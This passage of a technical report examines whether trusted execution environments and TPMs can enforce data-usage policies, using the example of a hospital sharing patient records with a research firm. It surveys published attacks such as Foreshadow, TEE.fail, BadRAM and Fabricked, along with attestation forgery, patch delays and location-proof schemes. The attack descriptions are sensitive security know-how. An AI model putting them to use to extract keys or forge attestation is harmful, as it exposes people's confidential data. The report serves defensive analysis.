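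The measurements cover the blockchain's fees but not the enclave's speed. At prices from March 2023, setting up the index cost about €187 on Ethereum, €2.17 on Avalanche and €0.65 on Polygon. One request for usage logs uses 42,000 units of "gas", Ethereum's measure of computation, which cost about €2.40 at the same prices. A hospital could afford that, but it might object that anyone can read the policies and file locations on a public blockchain unless the owner encrypts them.

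Another design, *DUCE*, uses the blockchain for decisions as well as records. It translates policy rules into programs that run on a permissioned blockchain, so part of the decision-making happens outside the recipient's machine. Its worked example is a rule to delete data after use. Its evaluation found the overhead reasonable compared with OAuth 2.0, a common standard for granting access to web services.

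### What the host still controls

An enclave runs on a host that supplies its clock, disk and network connection and decides when it gets processor time. SGX does not guarantee any of these services.

**Storage.** SGX has no replay-protected permanent memory, so the monitor needs a hardware counter like the one described earlier to enforce the read limit. Firmware Security's *SGX After Spectre and Meltdown* notes that Intel added such counters to the SGX development kit in version 1.8. Before each read, the monitor increments the counter and writes the new value into its sealed file. When it restarts, it accepts only a file whose value matches the counter. One hardware counter is enough for all the patients, because the file can hold a separate tally for each record.

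The machine may crash between the increment and the file update. Wagner points out that the values then disagree and the monitor can't start again. The monitor could accept a file that is one step behind, but the firm could then restore the previous file after a read so that the read isn't counted. Parno and colleagues, whose work Wagner discusses, proposed storing a chain of hashes of successive states in the TPM. The monitor can use this record to recover from a crash, but it has to check the entire chain. TPM memory is also small and wears out with frequent writing, which matters if every read of every record causes a write.

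The firm could also run two copies of the component that counts reads, sending every increment to one and every query to the other, which would always report zero. Both copies have the approved measurement, so attestation alone doesn't detect this. In Wagner's system, each component has a unique name, and an attested authority issues only one certificate per name. A new copy therefore can't get a certificate, but the hardware must still prevent the firm from cloning an existing component together with its sealed key.

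**Time and scheduling.** ReGov's enclave gets the date from a function called "get_trusted_time", but Basile and colleagues don't explain what makes that time trustworthy. More seriously, the untrusted half of the program has to start the expiry check. If Alice changes that half to skip the check, the photograph stays on her machine after day 20. If the enclave had a reliable clock, checking the date at every read would at least stop her from opening the photograph after that.

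If the hospital's server approves each read, the firm's clock no longer matters. But the firm can still obtain an approval on day 30, suspend the enclave and resume it on day 40. The hospital can limit the damage by making each approval cover one read of one record, though it can't guarantee that an approved read happens promptly.

**Network.** If a patient withdraws consent on day 10, the hospital tells the monitor to delete that patient's record, but the firm can block the message. Wagner considered requiring regular contact with the sender and having the monitor refuse all uses if the connection stayed down. He decided against it because ordinary network failures would lock out honest users, and attackers could cause such failures deliberately. He regards the damage from a blocked message as limited, since the original policy remains in force. That may satisfy a manufacturer sharing machine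 data, but it is harder for a patient to accept when the firm can read their record for another 20 days.

To enforce deletion, the monitor can erase the data key from its own memory, but it can't ensure that an old sealed copy is gone from the firm's disk. If the firm restores that copy and the monitor accepts it, the records are readable again. Deletion therefore needs the same rollback protection as the read counter. Alternatively, the monitor could never seal the key and instead request it from the hospital at the start of each session, and the hospital would stop supplying it after day 30.

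### Data that has left the enclave

When ReGov's enclave approves a request, it passes the file's contents to the untrusted half of the program, which forwards them to the application Alice is using. A decrypted copy then exists outside the enclave, on a computer she administers. The enclave can still count each opening toward the limit of 100, but Alice can make a permanent copy the first time she opens the file.

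Basile and colleagues rely on a list of approved applications that disable functions such as screenshots. The enclave requires identification from an application before releasing anything to it. But the application runs under Alice's operating system, and she may be able to alter the application or read its memory. Basile and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework can't prevent someone from photographing the screen. The location rule has a similar weakness, because the enclave gets the location from outside and Alice controls that input.

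The recipient can avoid releasing the file by running the whole analysis inside enclaves and taking out only the results. *Automatic Enforcement of Expressive Security Policies using Enclaves* defines a small model language with enclaves and a type system, a set of formal rules for checking such programs before they run. The type system can enforce erasure policies, which require a program to remove data at a certain point, and delimited-release policies, which let it release only specified information. These guarantees hold even if an attacker corrupts all the code outside the enclave.

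The hospital still has to decide what the program may release. Suppose it allows average blood pressure for any group of at least 100 patients. The firm requests the average for 101 patients, then for the same group without Ms Jones, and calculates her blood pressure from the difference. The policy permits both requests. To stop this, the monitor has to consider earlier requests too, so it needs a history that the firm can't roll back.

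### The hospital's terms, one by one

The table assumes that the firm runs its analysis inside enclaves and that the hardware withstands attack.

| Rule | Can the enclave enforce it? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Only the study's approved programs may process the records | Yes | The monitor checks each program's measurement before releasing a record to it |
| Each record may be read at most three times | With outside help | A hardware counter and protection against cloned monitors, or approval from the hospital's server for each read |
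| No reads after day 30 | With outside help | A trusted clock, or the hospital's server |
| The firm must delete the data after day 30 | With outside help, for data still inside enclaves | Rollback protection for the data key, or a key that the hospital supplies for each session |
| The firm may use the results only for the named study | No | A contract, and some way to discover breaches |
| Nobody may copy what appears on a screen | No | Supervision of the people who view it, or a ban on displaying records |

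The hospital's server can handle all three rules that need outside help. But if the hospital must keep a server online for the whole study, it could instead run the firm's analysis on its own machines. The enclave is more useful when the firm won't hand over its analysis program, for instance because it is a trade secret. An independent reviewer could then examine the program and vouch for its measurement, so the hospital wouldn't need to see the code. Enclaves are also useful when several hospitals contribute records and none wants to send its data to another.

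## Software and side-channel attacks on enclaves and TPMs

The enclave protects the hospital's data only if the firm cannot bypass the processor's isolation. Between 2018 and 2026 researchers bypassed it repeatedly, mostly with software alone, whereas attacks such as TEE.fail need hardware on the memory bus. Some of the researchers' attacks exposed the data inside one enclave or virtual machine. Others extracted an attestation key or made genuine hardware sign a false measurement, either of which lets the firm forge attestation evidence. Forgery is worse for the hospital, because the firm can then receive the data key in an ordinary program and ignore every term of the policy.

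### How a shared processor leaks

A side channel is an observable effect of a computation, other than its intended output, that reveals something about the data. Running time is the simplest example. Suppose the monitor looks up a patient's diagnosis in a table. The processor copies the relevant part of the table from main memory into its cache, a small, fast memory that other programs also use, and evicts other data to make room. If the firm's administrator filled the cache with their own data beforehand, they can time how long it takes to read that data back. A slow read shows which data the processor evicted, and therefore roughly which diagnosis the monitor looked up. Encrypting the enclave's memory does not prevent this, because the administrator never reads that memory.

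Power consumption leaks information in a similar way. AMD describes PowerHooK, an attack that recovers parts of encryption keys from the processor's power readings. AMD considers it another way to exploit known vulnerabilities and, for SEV-SNP, points to a supported configuration. The hospital would have to know about that configuration and require it.

Programmers can close many timing leaks by writing code that takes the same time and accesses the same memory whatever the secret is. Intel considered this the enclave developer's job, and *SGAxe* quotes the company as saying that "SGX does not defend against this adversary". Whoever reviews the firm's statistics package therefore has a lot to check.

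Careful code can't protect a secret that the processor leaks. Modern processors predict what a program will need next and start work before checking that the program is allowed to do it. If the check fails, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in the cache. The 2026 attack *SKYFALL* exploits one such prediction on AMD processors, which use a short hash of an address to predict where in the cache the data is. Two addresses can have the same hash, so an attacker who controls the host can choose a colliding address and sample data that a confidential VM has left behind.

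### Intel: attestation keys lost more than once

Foreshadow, an attack disclosed in 2018, used this kind of premature execution to read enclave secrets from the cache. An ordinary program without administrator rights could run the attack. In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues used it against the enclaves that Intel supplies, including the one that signs evidence. With the keys they extracted, they launched rogue enclaves and forged attestation responses. They say the extracted keys affect millions of devices.

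A privacy feature spread the damage beyond the compromised machines. SGX evidence at the time could not be linked to the processor that signed it, so a verifier could not refuse only the machine known to be compromised. Decipher quotes the researchers as warning that a single compromised machine was enough to erode trust in the whole SGX ecosystem. Intel responded by updating the microcode, the low-level code inside the processor, and issuing new attestation keys for patched machines.

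In 2020, SGAxe again obtained an attestation key, this time through a different cache leak, and the key let fake enclaves pass as genuine. ÆPIC Leak exploited a plain hardware bug in 2022. When an administrator read certain registers, they returned leftover data that could include enclave secrets and attestation keys. An attacker in a rented virtual machine would not normally have the necessary access, but the research firm's administrator has it by default.

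Downfall (2023) leaked data through an instruction that collects scattered values from memory. According to Cubist, a company that sells key management, it could bypass SGX and every other isolation boundary on five generations of Intel Core processors. TDXdown (2024) showed that the newer confidential VMs have similar problems. A malicious hypervisor could get around Intel's protection against running a VM one instruction at a time. It could also count instructions, which was enough to recover signing keys from vulnerable cryptographic code. Intel fixed the bypass in its TDX software, but developers still have to protect the code they run in the VM against instruction counting.

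### AMD: misleading the security processor

On AMD servers, the security processor that measures confidential VMs also signs their evidence. Several attacks target the VM directly instead of this processor. CacheWarp (2023) makes the main processor lose recent writes to memory, so the VM continues with old values, which could in principle include that of a read counter. StackWarp, disclosed in January 2026, manipulates a program's stack pointer. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it can recover an RSA private key from a single faulty signature and bypass password checks inside the VM. AMD released microcode updates for StackWarp in July and October 2025.

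Google researchers found a flaw, disclosed in February 2025, in how AMD processors check microcode signatures. The processors used a weak hash, so an attacker could get them to accept malicious microcode. The attack requires administrator access, according to The Hacker News. It would leave the VM's code and measurement unchanged, but the processor running that code could no longer be trusted.

The most damaging AMD attacks of 2026 target the interconnect, which carries requests between the processor's parts. SEV-SNP keeps a table of who owns each page of memory, and the hardware checks it to keep the hypervisor out of confidential VMs. The security processor has to write this table correctly at startup. In *Fabricked*, the attacker changes the routing so that those writes never arrive. The attacker's version of the table stays in place, and the security processor continues as if it had set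 up the protection.

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, assume an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's boot firmware but never touches the hardware. They used the corrupted table to replace a modified VM's measurement with one copied from an approved VM, which the security processor then signed, with a 100 percent success rate. They also used it to switch an attested VM into debug mode, in which the security processor decrypts memory for the hypervisor on request. Evidence normally reveals debug mode, but they switched it on after attestation, so the hospital's hardware check would have been correct when made but worthless a moment later. Over 1,006 experiments, the switch took 1.97 attempts on average, with a mean time of 1.59 milliseconds.

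In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) used the security processor as a confused deputy, a privileged component that an attacker tricks into misusing its privileges. The hypervisor requests a write to what looks like ordinary memory, but the write goes to the chip's internal controls and disables a protection. This attack too produced forged evidence and debug access, in 1 to 25 milliseconds, on both generations of AMD server processor they tested, and it did not need custom boot firmware.

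In *STALEUS*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) made the security processor ignore newer data in the main processor's caches, so the two processors read different data from the same memory. This gave them read and write access to a fully attested VM. According to the project's page, XCA's *Staleus* (2026), the attack requires hypervisor privileges but no particular code inside the victim VM.

An earlier attack, *RMPocalypse*, corrupted the ownership table in 2025 by exploiting data left in caches during startup. In November 2026, XCA's *Mior* presented another way to misroute the security processor's memory requests, this time to a device that the attacker controls, while the security processor's startup checks still passed.

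### TPMs

TPMs also perform computations on secret values that outsiders can time. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) measured how long TPMs took to produce elliptic-curve signatures and found that the time depended on secret values. An attacker could recover a private key from Intel's firmware TPM with about 1,300 measurements in less than two minutes. A separate chip from STMicroelectronics leaked too, although it had passed a formal security certification. In one experiment, the researchers recovered a VPN server's key over a network by timing 45,000 connections. Both manufacturers issued updates.

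faulTPM (2023) needed a few hours with the computer and equipment attached to its voltage supply. Jacob, Werling and colleagues disturbed the voltage of AMD's security processor at a precise moment, which made it accept unauthorised code, and then recovered the complete internal state of the firmware TPM running on it. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, note that confidential computing's standard security model generally excludes physical attacks like this. The hospital can't accept that exclusion, since the research firm owns the machine. The stolen state includes the secrets that protect the TPM's stored data, so the firm might also be able to rewrite the counter that limits each record to three reads.

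### The record, attack by attack

In the table, "forged evidence" means that the attacker made genuine hardware sign a false measurement without extracting its key.

| Year | Attack and target | Access needed | What was lost | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Foreshadow, Intel SGX | Ordinary program on the machine | Enclave secrets and attestation keys | Microcode, new attestation keys |
| 2019 | TPM-FAIL, Intel and STMicroelectronics TPMs | Ability to time signatures, in one case over a network | TPM signing keys | Firmware updates |
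| 2020 | SGAxe, Intel SGX | Program on the machine | Attestation keys | Microcode, new attestation keys |
| 2022 | ÆPIC Leak, Intel SGX | Administrator | Enclave secrets and attestation keys | Microcode and software updates |
| 2023 | Downfall, Intel processors including SGX | Ordinary program on the same core | Enclave secrets | Microcode |
| 2023 | CacheWarp, AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | Control of the VM | Microcode |
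| 2023 | faulTPM, AMD firmware TPM | Hours of physical access | The TPM's full state | No complete firmware fix |
| 2024 | TDXdown, Intel TDX | Hypervisor | Keys in vulnerable code | TDX update, safer code |
| 2025 | Microcode-signature flaw, AMD SEV-SNP | Administrator | VM confidentiality and integrity | Microcode and firmware |
| 2025 | RMPocalypse, AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | VM secrets, forged evidence | Firmware |
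| 2026 | StackWarp, AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | Control of the VM, keys inside it | Microcode |
| 2026 | Fabricked, AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor and boot firmware | VM secrets, forged evidence | Firmware |
| 2026 | BreakFAST, AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | VM secrets, forged evidence | Firmware |
| 2026 | Staleus, AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | VM secrets | AMD advisory |
| 2026 | BadFuse, AMD EPYC Milan | Administrator able to replace firmware | The seed behind all attestation keys on the chip | See below |
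| 2026 | Mior, AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor and boot firmware | VM secrets, forged evidence | Firmware |
| 2026 | Skyfall, AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | VM secrets | Microcode |

Most of the later attacks require control of the host, which the research firm has from the start.

### How a platform recovers

A patch helps the hospital only if the firm must prove it installed the patch. Chip makers therefore give firmware and microcode a security version number, which they raise when they fix a serious flaw. The attestation evidence includes this number, and the verifier can set a minimum.

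A vulnerable machine could simply claim a higher number, so the attestation key has to depend on the version too. Shen and Qin describe AMD's method. Each chip contains a secret root seed *s*, and versions run from 0 to 255. In simplified form, firmware at version *v* receives

$$k_v = H^{255-v}(s)$$

where the exponent is the number of times the chip applies the hash function *H*. Version 11 receives the seed after 244 hashes, and version 10 receives it after 245. Firmware at version 11 can apply one more hash to obtain version 10's value, but version 10 can't reverse a hash to obtain version 11's. An attacker who breaks old firmware can therefore sign only as old firmware. Intel's version number has a similar effect on SGX. Anjuna, a vendor of confidential computing software, explains that an increase in the number keeps newly provisioned private keys away from unpatched platforms.

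The verifier must still check that the machine's firmware versions are recent enough. AMD (2026) lists the minimum versions for each product in a bulletin covering BreakFAST. For example, the bootloader on EPYC 9004 processors must be at least version 12. A verifier that checks the signature and the monitor's measurement but not the firmware versions will accept a machine on which the attack still works. The verifier must also account for the VM later migrating to another machine. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) found that a cloud provider could trick a third party into believing that a VM was on up-to-date firmware, and proposed changes that would reveal a migration to a vulnerable machine.

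BadFuse undermines the version scheme. Shen and Qin used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021, in how the chip's built-in startup code decrypts the security processor's firmware, to run their own firmware on that processor. They then found that AMD had protected the chip's fuses, which hold permanent secrets, against reading but not properly against writing. This let them extract the root seed *s* on EPYC Milan, AMD's first SEV-SNP generation, entirely in software. An attacker who has *s* can compute the key for any version. AMD's bulletin sets a minimum SEV firmware version of 29 on these processors as its BreakFAST remedy, but the attacker can sign for that version too. A later update can't make an extracted seed secret again. The hospital could refuse all Milan machines, but that would also exclude those run by honest operators.

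### Deployments that keep accepting old machines

Patches can take months to reach a firm's server. Giersfeld and colleagues reported BreakFAST in September 2025. AMD sent fixes for its main server processors to manufacturers between 26 November and 15 December, and published the bulletin in May 2026. For Mior and Skyfall, The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* page lists SEV firmware and microcode dated August 2026, with platform firmware for server makers planned for November and December. Each manufacturer then has to prepare its own update, and the firm that owns the server has to install it, which it has no reason to do quickly if it wants to break the policy.

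Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers must learn of a flaw before it is made public so that they can patch it, even though the providers may be the attackers. Their customers learn of it later, and a sender such as the hospital would be among the last to know.

van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK*, a paper usually known as SGX.Fail, examined what happened in two commercial products. One was the SECRET network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep transactions private. The other was PowerDVD, which plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs and uses SGX to stop users from copying them. In both cases, as their summary *How Stuff Gets eXposed* reports, the vendors could not meet their security goals. The paper attributes this to slow updates and a complicated manual process.

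ÆPIC Leak was made public in August 2022, but vulnerable processors could still pass as trusted for months afterwards. The SECRET network's nodes shared a master key, and van Schaik and colleagues showed that an attacker could extract it from a vulnerable node. One such node was enough to expose everyone's transactions, even if the other operators had patched theirs.

A vendor can refuse old versions as soon as a flaw is public, but that cuts off honest users whose computer maker has not yet released an update. PowerDVD users in this position have paid for their discs and may blame the software when a film won't play. Cubist says SGX applications commonly run on unpatched machines because the time from discovery to patch is generally a year or more. The hospital has an easier choice because it can stop one study for a few weeks, though it would have to decide in advance that it is willing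 to.

### Is the approach unsound?

The case against TEEs rests less on the number of attacks than on how often the same weakness returns. Four attacks on the AMD interconnect, Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior, appeared within about a year. SKYFALL builds on an earlier family of attacks and exploits gaps in the mitigations for it. Giersfeld and colleagues describe their own targeted fixes as a stop-gap and call for more principled defences. New attacks on Intel's TEEs also kept appearing. Revisions of Cybernetica's *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (2025) added ÆPIC Leak in January 2023, Downfall a year later and TDXdown in February 2025. Manufacturers are unlikely to stop sharing caches and other parts of the chip, because performance depends on it.

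Defenders of the technology can reply that vendors fixed most of these flaws and that ordinary servers have flaws too. Anjuna argues that Foreshadow strengthened the case for attestation, since customers can use attestation to check that a server has the patch. Anjuna sells products that depend on SGX, but its argument is sound, because without attestation the hospital would have to trust the firm's claim that it had installed the patch. Attackers also now need more than an ordinary program, which was enough to steal an attestation key in 2018.

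That last point is weaker for usage control, because the firm already controls the hypervisor and boot firmware. The remaining obstacle is skill, and published exploit code reduces how much the firm needs. Schlüter and colleagues needed only a few hundred lines of code for each part of their attack, and they released them. A hospital with a strict verifier is protected because the firm would need a flaw that nobody has patched yet. Most research firms don't have one and wouldn't risk their business to use it on patient records, though an intelligence service might have several. The approach therefore seems reasonable against a recipient with limited means and something to lose, but a poor choice as the only barrier around data that a well-funded attacker wants.

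### What a patch cannot take back

A patch protects only the data the hospital releases afterwards. If the firm copied the records through a flaw in March, an update in May doesn't remove the copy. The hospital may never learn that the copy exists, since the victim VM in Fabricked can't detect even failed attempts.

Records that the firm did not copy in March may still be at risk. Sealing keys depend on the security version, and newer versions can derive older keys so that an update doesn't make stored data unreadable. Suppose the monitor sealed the hospital's data key before the patch. The firm can keep the sealed file, return the machine to the old firmware if the hardware allows it, and use the old flaw to get the key. It doesn't need to pass attestation again, because it already has everything the hospital sent. Similarly, the SECRET network's master key would have decrypted past transactions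 as well as new ones.

The hospital can limit the loss by encrypting each record under a different key and releasing a key only when the monitor needs that record. When the hospital hears of a new attack, it can stop releasing keys until the firm proves that it has patched the machine. Records whose keys it has never released stay unreadable, but a leaked diagnosis remains sensitive for as long as the patient lives.

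## TEE.fail and attacks by someone who holds the machine

The hospital can defend against most software attacks by requiring a patched machine. That doesn't work if the research firm opens the server and tampers with its memory modules. In 2024 and 2025, researchers demonstrated four such attacks (BadRAM, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail), none of which needed much more than $1,000 of equipment.

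### Reading the memory bus

The TEE.fail attack became public in October 2025. It uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets the attacker record the signals between them. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built one for DDR5, the memory in current servers, and connected it to an outdated logic analyser. They bought the parts second-hand, needed only tweezers and simple soldering irons, and spent less than $1,000. Earlier work had estimated that such a setup cost about $170,000, and companies running TEE-based services had often dismissed physical attacks as needing a laboratory and expensive equipment.

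The attacker must also control the operating system's kernel. The interposer covers only one of the server's memory channels, and the processor keeps much of its data in caches, so the attacker uses the kernel to make the data they want pass the interposer at a known moment. The research firm has that control, but a thief who broke into a server room normally would not.

The processor encrypts TEE memory deterministically, so the same 16-byte block written to the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext (Intel, 2026). Suppose the policy monitor stores the HIV status of each patient it processes at the same memory address. The firm would see one ciphertext for "positive" and another for "negative", and if it knew one patient's status, it could tell which ciphertext was which. Cryptographic code also handles values from small sets, so repeated ciphertexts can reveal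 a private key.

Constant-time code, which is written to prevent timing leaks, doesn't stop the attack because the values still cross the memory bus. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time code inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine. The processor was one of AMD's newest and had ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a confidential VM's encrypted memory. Ciphertext hiding has no effect on an interposer, which reads the bus directly.

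### What the stolen keys allowed

On Intel servers, the attack extracted the provisioning certification key, on which both SGX and TDX attestation depend. The servers were fully patched and had the attestation status "UpToDate", so a hospital that checked firmware versions would still accept evidence forged with such a key. Intel responded to earlier key thefts, such as Foreshadow, with microcode updates and new keys. But Chuang and colleagues report that Intel indicated a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption engine in current processors.

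Chuang and colleagues tried the attack on real deployments. One was BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions and handles millions of dollars a month. They showed how a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without anyone noticing.

Chuang and colleagues also attacked dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software containers in TDX. Some dstack applications use Nvidia GPUs, which produce their own attestation evidence. Nvidia's scheme relies on a confidential VM as its trust anchor, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains, so forged TDX evidence undermines the GPU evidence too. They presented GPU evidence from a different computer as their own. Two applications, a host for Jupyter notebooks and a front end for a language model,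 then passed Nvidia's attestation while running without TEE protection. A user of such a service would have seen acceptable evidence even though the operator could read every prompt.

Better protection for the attestation key would not have stopped every attack, because someone who holds the machine can also take other secrets directly from an enclave. Chuang and colleagues did this on the SECRET network, whose master key researchers had already extracted once through ÆPIC Leak. They took a node's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without forging any evidence. Similarly, the research firm could run the genuine monitor, pass attestation honestly and try to recover the hospital's data key from the memory traffic.

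### Three related attacks

The BadRAM attack, from 2024, uses a memory module that reports a false size, according to SecurityWeek's *BadRAM Attack Uses $10 Equipment to Break AMD Processor Protections*. The processor then treats two addresses as separate when they lead to the same physical location. An attacker can use the duplicate address, called an alias, to get around the protection on the original. De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025) report in *BadRAM* that the attack needs one-time access to the module and breaks SEV-SNP attestation. AMD's firmware now checks for aliases when the machine starts. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, the attestation evidence records that this check has finished, so the hospital can require a completed check.

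Battering RAM gets past that check because its interposer behaves normally during startup and creates the aliases later. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, puts the cost at under €50. WireTap, an earlier attack from the group that produced TEE.fail, used the same method of matching repeated ciphertexts on the older DDR4 memory.

| Attack | Equipment | Target | Result | Vendor's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
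| BadRAM (2024) | Altered memory module, about $10 | SEV-SNP | Broken attestation | Alias check at startup |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Interposer that creates aliases, under $50 | SGX on DDR4 servers | Read and write access to enclave memory | None for DDR4 servers |
| WireTap (2025) | Interposer that only listens, about $1,000 | SGX on DDR4 servers | Attestation keys | None |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Interposer that only listens, under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on DDR5 servers | Attestation keys, secrets inside TEEs | None |

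The cheaper attacks interfere with memory addressing, which the processor may be able to detect. An interposer that only reads memory traffic changes nothing in memory, so integrity checks cannot detect it. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* attributes WireTap's higher cost partly to its logic analyser, but a saving of $950 is unlikely to determine whether a research firm cheats.

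### "Out of scope"

AMD and Intel responded to TEE.fail on 28 October 2025. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. It gave the same answer to a report by several of the BadRAM and Battering RAM researchers in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel acknowledged in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the method extends to its 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but kept its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope.

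Intel had stated that position after WireTap and Battering RAM. It said that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and no protection against altered or replayed memory, and that it had published these limits in 2021. It therefore didn't plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. Intel advised keeping servers in secure premises and using cloud providers with independent physical security (The Hacker News, 2025).

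The AMD primer defends the decision to leave physical attacks out of the threat model, arguing that the attacks "confirm rather than refute" it. The vendors had said they did not protect against physical attacks, and researchers then used physical attacks to break in. Schneier (2025) rejects this argument in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. He grants that the attacks need physical access but says that is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

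The vendors published the exclusion, but their other statements could mislead a buyer. In a white paper on TDX, Intel claimed that the technology strengthened defences against some physical attacks on memory, including capturing and aliasing its contents. It expressly excluded only replay. A hospital that read this could reasonably have expected TDX to offer some resistance to an interposer.

The vendors' position is defensible for a cloud host with guarded premises. TEE.fail requires someone to open the server and also run a modified kernel on it. A technician in the building may be able to do the first, and a remote intruder the second, but few people can do both. The provider itself could, but Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Proof of Cloud* that it would lose far more in reputation and future revenue if discovered than it could gain. The customer still doesn't have to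 trust the provider's hypervisor but does have to trust its physical security, which is a real loss for anyone who chose a TEE to avoid trusting the provider at all.

Treating physical attacks as "out of scope" excludes the main adversary in usage control, a recipient who owns the server. Chuang and colleagues point out that many blockchain services are in a similar position because they accept any machine with valid attestation evidence, wherever it is. The researchers designed their setup to be within reach of hobbyists and have published the schematics.

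A TEE on the firm's premises still has some value to the hospital. It stops a curious employee from opening a record a fourth time, and a firm caught with an interposer in its server would struggle to claim the breach was accidental. But the hospital can't rely on the TEE to keep the records from a firm that has decided to take them.

Someone could extract a processor's key months or years before the current owner installs the processor, as Elod points out in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's user forum. Even a guarded data centre that buys second-hand processors might therefore install one whose key an attacker already has. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) suggests that operators reset the attestation data on each machine before using it, for example with Intel's SGX Factory Reset.

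### Proving that a machine is in a guarded place

Intel's advice about secure premises helps only if the hospital can check where a machine is. Ordinary attestation evidence identifies the software and the processor but not the building. In June 2025, months before TEE.fail, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* proposed checking location through the processor's unique identifier or having a certifying body vouch for it. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services have been adding location checks or lists of approved processors since TEE.fail was disclosed.

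Sakurai's TEE Anchor is one of the simpler designs:

1. A data-centre operator reads a server's chip identifier from data signed by the processor's vendor.
2. The operator issues a certificate for that identifier, signed under its own root key.
3. The hospital verifies the server's attestation evidence in the usual way.
4. The hospital compares the chip identifier from that evidence with the one in the operator's certificate, and refuses the machine if they differ.

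If the firm steals the attestation key from its own server, the vendor's certificate still ties that key to that server's chip. No trusted operator has certified the chip, so the hospital rejects the forged evidence. Checking for the operator's certificate takes about five milliseconds. An operator that sells a server can revoke its own certificate for the chip without waiting for Intel or AMD.

Intel is developing something similar for SGX and TDX, called Platform Ownership Endorsements. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft internet standard from July 2026, defines an endorsement as a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The signer can be the owner, a cloud provider or a fleet manager, rather than Intel. Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default, and the draft has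 no built-in way to revoke them, so Bronk and colleagues advise shorter periods. With the default, a data centre could sell a server after two years, and the hospital could go on trusting it as the data centre's for another three unless it heard about the sale some other way. AMD already offers cloud providers a signing key tied to the provider, but Sakurai doubts that other organisations can get one.

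Data Center Execution Assurance, a design by Rezabek and colleagues, uses a TPM instead. The cloud provider certifies the server's TPM, and the hospital checks that the evidence from the TPM and the confidential VM comes from the same machine. On rented bare-metal servers, this check also verifies the hypervisor, which chip certificates don't do. Sakurai, whose own design competes with this one, objects that it brings in the TPM's weaknesses, such as TPM-FAIL. It is also slower, taking about 300 milliseconds for a quote from a virtual TPM and 550 for one from a physical TPM.

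The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared registry of chip identifiers and locations. Its members may inspect a machine in person or attach tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must approve each entry. This costs more than issuing a certificate, but the hospital doesn't have to rely on one company's word.

All of these methods depend on who vouches for the machine. Any organisation can issue TEE Anchor certificates, including the research firm, but a certificate from the firm for its own server would be worthless to the hospital. The hospital needs an operator with no interest in the records. Rezabek and colleagues describe the data centre as a disinterested third party that both sides trust. The firm would rent a certified server there, run its analysis in a TEE and never have physical access to the machine. It would have to pay rent and give up using its own hardware. The hospital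 would have to trust the operator's physical security, because it can't verify that security from a certificate.

### Stronger encryption and sealed hardware

A more direct remedy is to change the ciphertext on every write. SGX on consumer processors did this, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons, according to Sakurai. Chuang and colleagues say that more research is needed to combine such encryption with the large memories of modern servers. De Meulemeester and Wilke list strong memory encryption as a principled solution that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix.

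Recent Xeon processors have an optional integrity mode, which stores a short cryptographic check value with each 64 bytes of memory. Intel recommends it against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. The check values take up space otherwise used for error correction, so the server becomes less reliable. The mode doesn't stop an interposer from reading memory. Even with the mode on, Intel's April 2026 technical paper lists confidentiality against physical attackers as only partial and replay protection as absent.

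Programmers can add some protection by mixing a fresh random value into each block every time they write it. Intel warns that adding randomness only once just makes the attacker's dictionary larger. A news passage quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post describes a version that puts a 64-bit counter next to every 64 bits of data, which would halve the usable memory. The hospital could require fresh values for the data key and the diagnoses, but the firm could still attack Intel's own attestation enclave, which only Intel can rewrite.

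Putting the memory inside the processor package would remove the exposed connection, but De Meulemeester and Wilke note that doing so limits the memory's size and makes the system inflexible. Soldering the modules to the motherboard is less effective. Readers of Schneier's post objected that an attacker could clip onto the pins and a remote party has no good way to confirm that the memory is soldered.

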